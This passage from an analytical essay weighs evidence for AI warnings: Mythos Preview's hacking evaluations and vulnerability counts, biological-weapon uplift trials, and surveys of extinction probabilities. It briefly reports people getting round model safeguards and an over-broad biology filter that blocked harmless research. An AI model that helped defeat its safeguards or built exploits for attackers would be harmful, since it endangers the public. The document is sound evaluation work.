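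The first point is right about one prominent result, from a test on the Firefox browser that left out the browser's sandbox. Anthropic had reported that Mythos Preview produced working exploits (ways of taking advantage of a flaw) 181 times in that test, while Anthropic's previous best model had managed two in several hundred attempts. But Anthropic said Mythos Preview had also defeated fully protected browsers and operating systems. In April, outsiders could not check most of those cases because the evidence for them was hashes.

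The point about downloadable models rests on work by the security company AISLE, which found that small models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier when someone has already picked out the right code. Once outsiders had access to Mythos, they could test Marcus's claim that it was only incrementally better.

### What outside tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access and published its results within about ten days of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73% on expert-level hacking exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of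 ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

With three successes in ten attempts, the model's underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 10% and 60%. More importantly, nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The institute therefore independently verified a narrower claim than the one in Anthropic's announcement.

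In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* brought together the public evidence. It treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reaches different conclusions about each.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and fitted a trend to the scores of earlier models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had reported that the two models were about equal. Epoch found that this was partly because they had used results from an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners. The index isn't wholly independent, because some of its scores came from Anthropic and OpenAI, but several of the big jumps were on tests that the companies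 did not run.

That is hard to reconcile with Marcus's third point. It is also relevant to Anthropic's reason for withholding the model. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at building exploits worried Anthropic more than its skill at finding flaws. But they wrote this in May, and the April announcement had led with the thousands of flaws.

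Epoch thought it was unclear how much Mythos Preview helped people find flaws in practice. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits, and people find more flaws when they search harder. Measuring how much of the increase came from the model would require giving an older model the same budget and code, and Epoch found no such comparison.

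The maintainers of curl, a small program for moving data that is among the most heavily checked in the world, came closest to providing one. Other AI tools had already scanned curl's code when Mythos Preview reported five findings, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version of the browser with Opus 4.6. Both reports could be accurate, because curl may have had few flaws left to find.

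### How severe, and how many false alarms

Anthropic gradually published some of the figures that Khlaaf had asked for, and they were less flattering than the first ones. In April it said that its contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's 22 May update, reports that reviewers had by then checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical, and that 90.6% of them were real but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. The two samples may differ in other ways, but anyone who extrapolated from the first would have expected reviewers to confirm more of the high and critical ratings.

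The software's maintainers judged the model's findings even more harshly. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Patrick Garrity (2026) checked the ledger nearly five months into the programme. Of the flaws that both had rated, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws, while the ledger showed 202. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells vulnerability data, but anyone could repeat the count.

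By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those real. That suggests a low rate of false alarms, but Anthropic hired the firms. It also sends the most serious findings for review first, so the 31,590 not yet reviewed may include a higher share of false alarms. The total covers several Claude models, which makes it a poor guide to what Mythos Preview in particular can do.

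Developers had repaired 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 12%. In June, Schneier (2026) had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it about the rest. The low repair rate could mean that maintainers think the flaws are unimportant or that they are overwhelmed, and some did ask Anthropic to slow down. Because so few flaws have been repaired, many of the details are still secret, and the reason Anthropic gave in April for withholding them still applies to most of its findings.

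### Officials and banks

Governments and banks acted before Epoch's review. About ten days after the announcement, German banks said they were consulting the authorities and security experts, and the Bank of England said testing of AI risks had intensified, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 20 April that the US Treasury Secretary had met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the White House and that large banks were strengthening their defences. At that point, the AI Security Institute's test was almost the only substantial evidence from outside the programme.

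Officials knew some things the public did not. Anthropic had been briefing the US government, and The Observer's *Anthropics Mythos AI heralds a new era of cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency was already using the model. The administration had earlier called the company an "unacceptable" national security risk. Anthropic had reported in 2025 that spies were using its models to hack, which may have made the new warning easier to believe.

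The precautions carried fairly little risk, since a bank that repairs its software faster is better off even if Mythos turns out to be ordinary. Because banks had reason to act either way, their alarm was poor evidence that the warning was right. Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". Peter Swire, a professor of cybersecurity at Georgia Tech, said security chiefs and vendors have a rational incentive to stress the worst outcome. Both men thought Mythos was a significant advance, and Swire said a large fraction of his colleagues regarded it as roughly what they had expected.

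### The release in June

On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. *Behold Mythos!* describes it as a version with safety classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos 5, a sister model without those classifiers.

Marcus saw this as proof that the April warning had been a performance. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he described the sequence as "scare, hype, release" and traced it back to GPT-2. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all worked on the 2019 GPT-2 announcement at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. But Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to offer models of this class widely, once it had better safeguards, so the release did not contradict its stated plan. The timing is harder to explain, because on 22 May Anthropic wrote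 that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. Eighteen days later it judged that its own safeguards were strong enough, and the public could not see what had changed.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

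Anthropic was now offering reassurance, and readers had to take its account of the demonstration on trust. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) points out that officials had not published the order, so readers could not consult the government's account either. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), a claim too vague to test.

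### Did Anthropic cry wolf?

By June the world had not ended, as Marcus pointed out, and he had told people in April not to panic. Mathew Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, adapts the fable of the boy who cried wolf to describe this suspicion: the boy is also selling shares in Wolf Inc. and would like the villagers to put him in charge of wolves. (The last part is a charge of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules by an industry for its own benefit.)

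Whether a few months without a disaster count against a warning depends on how much the precaution reduced the risk. Suppose a listener initially thinks a warning is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, an unrestricted release has an 80% chance of causing a visible disaster within a year, and the precaution cuts this to 10%. If it is false, the chance of a disaster that people would blame on the model is 2% with or without the precaution.

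A year then passes with no disaster. If the company took the precaution, this outcome was 90% likely under a true warning and 98% likely under a false one, so the listener's confidence in the warning should fall only from 50% to 48%. If the company took no precaution, the probabilities are 20% and 98%, and confidence should fall from 50% to 17%.

A listener who thinks the precaution was useless should also move to 17%, even though the company took it. Critics and supporters of Anthropic can therefore reason correctly from the same uneventful spring and end up further apart than they started. The quiet months can't settle their disagreement, because they disagree about whether the precaution was useful.

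The warning about GPT-2 is easier to check because anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019. It is not known to have caused the flood of fake news that people feared. Such misuse is hard to detect, but a large effect would probably have left traces, so the warning looks exaggerated. This one case is some reason to doubt the later warning about Claude Mythos Preview, which came from some of the same people. It is no reason to doubt the AI Security Institute's results, which don't rely on their claims.

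The precaution with Mythos Preview has not ended the way it did with GPT-2. The public got Fable 5 with classifiers, and the absence of a catastrophe since then is evidence about that product. Sceptics also pointed out that GPT-5.5 was released without causing a catastrophe, but on Epoch's figures it was considerably weaker than Mythos Preview at building exploits.

The most informative evidence would come from software that the precaution did not protect. Suppose another developer releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. Researchers could then compare attacks on software that the Glasswing partners had repaired with attacks on similar unrepaired software. If attacks rose mainly on the unrepaired software, the warning was true and the repairs worked. If attacks rose on both, the danger was real and the repairs had failed. If attacks rose on neither, the warning was probably wrong,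 though attackers might just be slow. Researchers would need to compare each group's attack rate with its own earlier rate, because Glasswing's partners are richer and better defended than most organizations.

Outsiders could gather some useful evidence without waiting for a dangerous release. A tester could give Mythos Preview and several older tools the same code and budget, including code whose flaws developers had already fixed, and count the real discoveries and false alarms. Testers could also run the model against networks with active defenders, which the AI Security Institute said it intended to do in future evaluations.

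Another test is whether criminals start using the flaws in Anthropic's ledger against the many organisations that install repairs late. If they do, the repairs probably protected everyone else. A further test is how often other people find the same flaws independently. Garrity counted 18 that developers had repaired before Anthropic reported them. If independent discovery is common, the flaws were dangerous whether or not Anthropic released its model, and withholding it gained less time than the company hoped.

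## Claims that AI helps people make biological weapons

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a biological weapon to see whether AI helps, so they have tested written plans and harmless laboratory work instead. Even so, the warning that AI helps people make biological weapons is one of the most thoroughly tested warnings about AI, and one version of it included a date by which the danger was expected.

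### Amodei's testimony in 2023

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic told a US Senate subcommittee that AI might soon let many more people carry out a large biological attack. He wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that some steps in making such a weapon required expert knowledge that people could not find in textbooks or on Google. Anthropic and biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI could supply that knowledge, and found that the models of the time could fill in some of the steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that, without safeguards, AI would be able to fill in all of them in two to three years.

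The deadline for the prediction therefore fell between July 2025 and July 2026. The prediction is still hard to judge, because "substantial risk" is not a number and Amodei assumed there would be no safeguards. Companies did add safeguards, so a fair test needs models without them, which the public does not have.

Amodei also left out most of his evidence. He did not tell the public which steps the models could fill in, what the experts had asked or how often the answers were right. He said he was describing the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He added that officials who had already heard more found the results "disquieting". He gave no reason for withholding the rest, but a list of the hard steps that AI can help with would be an obvious information hazard.

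Others soon repeated Amodei's warning without some of his qualifications. The Washington Times (2023) quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal as saying at the hearing that "it's not even the future, it's here and now", and that the worst biological dangers might arrive in under two years. TRT World added in the headline of *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) that the risk "could cause human extinction". Amodei had discussed extinction separately, as a long-term danger from highly autonomous AI.

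### Why uplift needs a comparison group

A chatbot that correctly answers a dangerous question may make no difference, because the person could have found the answer with a search engine. Researchers therefore try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with other tools such as web search. They randomly assign people to use either AI and the internet or only the internet, and give both groups the same task.

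Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory work, some with the company's model Claude and some with only the internet. Everybody did surprisingly well, and Anthropic saw no sign of uplift from Claude. Without the internet-only group, the success of the people using Claude would have looked like evidence of danger.

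### Two studies from January 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early comparison that the research institute RAND ran with models from summer 2023. Twelve teams of three people played attackers and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. For each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a chatbot. Eight experts then scored how workable each plan was on a scale from 1 to 9.

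The teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time. The experts considered none of the plans good enough to carry out.

But only four of the twelve teams worked without a chatbot. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval running from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The people on a team seemed to matter more than whether they had a chatbot. An extra team of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards scored 5.24, the highest score, although fewer experts marked its plan. Mouton and colleagues attributed the plan's biological strength mainly to the team's diligent reading of scientific papers.

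RAND announced that language models "do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack" by non-state groups. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought this might overstate the result, because the study had looked only at planning. RAND also said there was no difference when it had only failed to find one, and a study of twelve teams is too small to rule one out. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, two other RAND researchers, Brent and McKelvey (2025), reached the opposite conclusion about newer models. They cited examples that they thought showed models were "already capable of guiding motivated users". But examples alone don't show how much more a model helps than a search engine does.

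In the same month as RAND's study, OpenAI published a larger one, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which covers 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. All the participants had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. They worked on five written tasks about the stages of making and releasing a biological weapon, and experts marked the answers out of ten without knowing who had used GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. The biologists had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and some spent time trying to get round its safeguards.

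OpenAI described this difference as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that it was not statistically significant. Because it had made many comparisons, which raises the chance of a fluke, OpenAI set a stricter standard for each one. According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy. The company itself doubted that the usual standard was right for this purpose. Scientists set a high bar for announcing an effect to avoid false alarms, but in a test meant to warn of a catastrophe, missing a real danger may be the worse mistake.

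OpenAI withheld almost all of the tasks and the marking scheme as information hazards, so outsiders can check its statistics but can't judge whether the tasks were the right ones. It also kept the study small partly because every participant would learn something about making biological weapons.

### "Cannot rule out" and "has shown"

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. Its policy required these safeguards for models that could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because, according to its announcement, ruling this out was not possible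 "in the way it was for every previous model".

Anthropic's evidence included another planning trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. Of the seven companies the institute compared, only Anthropic had such a trial. People using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet, and their plans had fewer critical failures. But The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic as saying that its new models also made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

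Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success. The company runs a trial and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates.

- If the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.5, the company has ruled out a doubling.
- If it runs from 2.3 to 4.0, the company has shown one.
- If it runs from 0.8 to 2.8, the company can't rule out a doubling and hasn't shown one either.

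Small trials give wide confidence intervals, so a company that runs a poor test will be unable to rule out much, even if its model is harmless. Readers need to know how good the test was to judge how worrying the words "cannot rule out" are.

News reports did not always make the distinction clear. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, in TIME, opened by saying that the newest models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons". Later in the article, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said, "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* quotes the same caveat, but its full headline also has the models "Create Biological Weapons".

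Even people who read Anthropic's own words had trouble understanding them. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was "slightly confused" about how a model that had reached the threshold differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Bengio and colleagues gave policymakers an accurate account in February 2026, writing that several companies had added safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

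### The trial with 153 novices

Between June and August 2025, researchers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them all a four-hour course in using AI. They then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

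The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks, which together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. They gave the participants goals but no instructions, and allowed unlimited attempts. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

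Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant across all 153 people. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference by the usual standard. However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for having made several comparisons, and people who attended that often may not be typical. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

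Few people finished, so Hong and colleagues also looked at how far everyone got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people completed the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. They also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled analysis is weaker evidence than the main result because they had not planned it in advance.

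The participants' impressions would have been a poor guide to whether AI helped. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Outsiders can check a good deal of this trial because Hong and colleagues published their plans and analysis code. They also disclosed that after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, they lowered the pass mark for one task to match what their own staff could achieve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly funded the trial, and staff at several AI companies helped design it. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

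### How large an effect the trial could have detected

Five people in the internet group completed the central tasks. For the difference to be significant, at least 13 of the 77 people in the AI group (16.9%) would have had to complete them, which is more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. Hong and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, in AI's favour, if AI makes no difference. That probability is 0.064 for 12 successes, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and 0.041 for 13.

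A model that really did raise the success rate to 16.9% would produce 13 or more successes only about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true rate with AI has to be higher still. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, a common approximation is

p₂ − p₁ = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The 1.645 corresponds to the 5% cut-off and the 0.842 to the 80% chance. With p₁ at 0.066 and groups of 76 and 77, p₂ is about 0.20, so the trial could reliably detect a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. Hong and colleagues' own calculation gives similar results, with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

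The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. These models are therefore unlikely to have multiplied novices' chances by three or more, but they may have doubled or reduced them. Someone could accurately report either that AI gave novices no statistically significant help or that scientists cannot rule out that AI doubles a novice's chances.

Before the trial, the team assumed that 18.8% of people would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. In both predictions, AI slightly more than doubles the success rate, and the trial does not rule out an effect of that size. But it shows that the work was much harder for beginners than expected, with or without AI.

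The low success rate is reassuring in itself. Of the 77 people with AI, 73 failed to complete the central tasks in eight weeks, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and the tasks were simpler than the real work. An attacker would also have to find the equipment and materials, but might have more training, more time or more skill at questioning a model. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

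### The thresholds in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026 the models in the trial were long out of date. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models had come close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological knowledge, which made benchmarks less useful for tracking the danger. High scores on such tests had also not led to much success for the novices in the laboratory.

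Anthropic now had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons (CB-1) and a higher one for new weapons (CB-2). According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had changed its policy in February 2026 to rely less on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk.

In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In its September system card, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 too. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*,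 but doubted that tests like Anthropic's would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Outsiders face the same obstacles in checking Anthropic's warning about Opus 5.5 and its reassurance about Mythos 5.2. They can read the system cards to see whether Anthropic followed its own policy, and they can ask the public models dangerous questions to see what the safeguards block. They can't test the models without safeguards unless Anthropic invites them. In 2025 Anthropic also declined to describe the kinds of attack it was most worried about, in case this encouraged someone to try one. That is a reasonable precaution, but without such a description outsiders can't tell whether a company is testing for the right things. When Anthropic says it is treating a model as having reached a threshold, outsiders also can't tell from that wording alone whether the company has shown that the model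 has the ability or has only failed to rule it out.

### Did the warnings outrun the evidence?

A sceptic can point out that Amodei based his 2023 warning to the Senate on evidence the public could not see, and that the RAND and OpenAI studies and the laboratory trial then found no significant effect on their main measures. OpenAI noted that much dangerous information was already online, yet biological attacks remained rare. Mouton and colleagues count 36 in 50 years, out of more than 200,000 terrorist attacks. This suggests that attackers mainly lack something other than information, such as laboratory skill. The trial also did not show AI filling in "all the missing pieces" for beginners, as Amodei thought it might within two to three years, though the trial took place at the start of that period.

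Anthropic's defenders can reply that the evidence is bound to lag behind the danger. No ethics board would approve the decisive experiment, and every acceptable substitute leaves out part of the problem. Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. Anthropic made a similar point about RAND's study, arguing that its own 2025 planning trial showed how much models had improved since 2023. The evidence dilemma is therefore especially severe here, because legislators who wait for proof about the current models may never get it.

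The sceptic is right that Amodei's 2023 warning went beyond what the public could check, and Amodei could have released more of the figures without helping an attacker. But the later studies were too small to show that he was wrong. The ban on the decisive experiment only partly excuses their size, because researchers could still run a larger trial with harmless materials. By the same approximation as before, they would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. That would be expensive, but it would cost far less than developing a frontier model.

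Some precautions are worth taking whatever such a trial finds. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report from August 2026 with nine proposals, including making it harder to get the materials for a weapon and preparing public health services for an outbreak. Both would also help against an attacker who didn't use AI. RAND's proposal to protect certain biological tools and datasets is harder to judge, because medical researchers use them too.

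Safeguards on the models also block some harmless uses. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad filter on biology, which let it release the model weeks or months earlier than it otherwise could have. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic later rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses. If the model gives attackers little real help, the researchers whose questions the first version blocked lost time with almost no gain in safety.

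## Stated probabilities of human extinction

A person who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% is reporting how confident they are. They expect it about as much as they would expect to draw the one red ball from a bag of ten. Economists often explain such beliefs with bets. To someone who thinks an event has a 10% chance, a ticket that pays $100 if it happens is worth $10. Bets work badly for extinction because nobody would be left to collect, so outsiders can't easily test even whether the speaker believes the figure.

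An extinction probability needs a date, a definite event and any conditions attached to it, and many well-known estimates lack at least one of these. According to the notes in mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's essay *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50% without giving a date. Klainerman also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher gave a figure of over 10%.

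Other figures also cover catastrophes short of extinction, such as a disaster that killed a billion people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole.

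Writers also obscure which event a number refers to when they repeat it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), named after the field's slang for these estimates, cites the philosopher Toby Ord as giving human extinction a one in six chance by 2100. Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe over the next century, which includes a permanent collapse that some people survive. The paper also attributes a figure below 0.01% to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about 7,000 times lower than Williams's.

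### Nine uneventful years

Suppose one person gives extinction a 10% chance over the next ten years, another gives it 0.4%, and each thinks the risk is the same every year. The first person's yearly risk is about 1.05% and the second's about 0.04%. Their chances of everyone getting through nine years are

first person: 0.90^(9/10) = 0.910

second person: 0.996^(9/10) = 0.996

Nine years then pass without a catastrophe. The likelihood ratio is 0.910 / 0.996, or about 0.91, so an observer who began at even odds between the two people now gives the first about a 48% chance of being right. That is a shift of two percentage points over nearly the whole period. At that rate, it would take about 290 years of survival to lower the first person's chance to 5%. An extinction would favour the first person by about 25 to one, but no observer would be left to use that evidence.

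Suppose the same two people forecast rain in a dry town, one saying 10% every day and the other 0.4%. If thirty days pass without rain, the ratio is about 0.05, and the observer gives the first person less than a 5% chance of being right. If it rains on three of the thirty days, the ratio is about 1,000 to one in the first person's favor. Real weather forecasters' predictions differ less than this, but a few months of daily results are usually enough to tell a good forecaster from a bad one.

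### The statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence warning that included no numbers. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as with other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both Turing Award winners, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders had not signed.

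The Center confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, so there is little doubt about who signed. There is not much else to check, because the sentence is a claim about priorities and gives no probability, date or account of how extinction would happen. Someone who put the risk at 0.5% could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50%. The lack of detail may have been deliberate. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble saying that people found it hard to voice such concerns and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion".

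The Center's headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the sentence, in which the signatories had compared priorities but not the sizes of the risks.

The signatures are good evidence that many well-informed people took the danger seriously, including some who ran companies that regulation could hurt. But many signatories had read the same arguments and each other's work, so the hundreds of signatures are not all independent endorsements. *An International Agreement* nevertheless cites the statement as evidence of a "broad consensus in the field" when arguing for a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It also cites a survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance and the other 62% gave them a lower chance.

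### What AI researchers answered

That survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), is the largest of its kind. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to 18,459 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They offered participants $50 and kept the invitation vague so that it would not mainly attract people with strong views about risk. They got 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

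In one question, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median respondent gave 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%. They also asked random groups of respondents one of three more direct questions.

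| Chance of human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| From future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| From human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers, so a journalist could report either the 5% median or the 16% mean from the same 1,321 people. Neither figure is strictly a probability of extinction, since people could lose all power over their future and still be alive.

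The estimate in the last row should be no higher than the estimate for extinction from AI overall, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a mean 3.2 points higher than those asked the broader question. The gap is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the narrower wording brought a particular story to mind.

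Wording had a much bigger effect elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every *task* by 2047, but at every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times apart, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were far lower when people had first seen example odds of rare events. The way a question is asked probably affects AI researchers less, though how much less is unclear.

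The other 85% of those invited did not reply. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that this had skewed the results and found no large effect. But the 38% who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance were roughly 1,030 people, under 6% of those invited. The share of everyone invited who would give such outcomes that chance is probably closer to 38% than 6%, but the replies alone are not enough to establish that.

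The respondents also forecast other developments that have since happened earlier than they expected. They expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, but it took about three. Klainerman's notes cite OpenAI's October 2026 collection of new results and a *Le Monde* article quoting a complaint that OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research". An error of nearly two decades on a question much closer to their own work than extinction is a reason to have less confidence in the 5% figure, though it doesn't show whether that figure is too high or too low.

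More recent surveys have asked narrower groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a slightly altered version of the first question in the table. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the researchers' median, and the mean was 50.5%. People who attend an event about AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

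Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher probabilities. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may seek them out.

### Experts against trained forecasters

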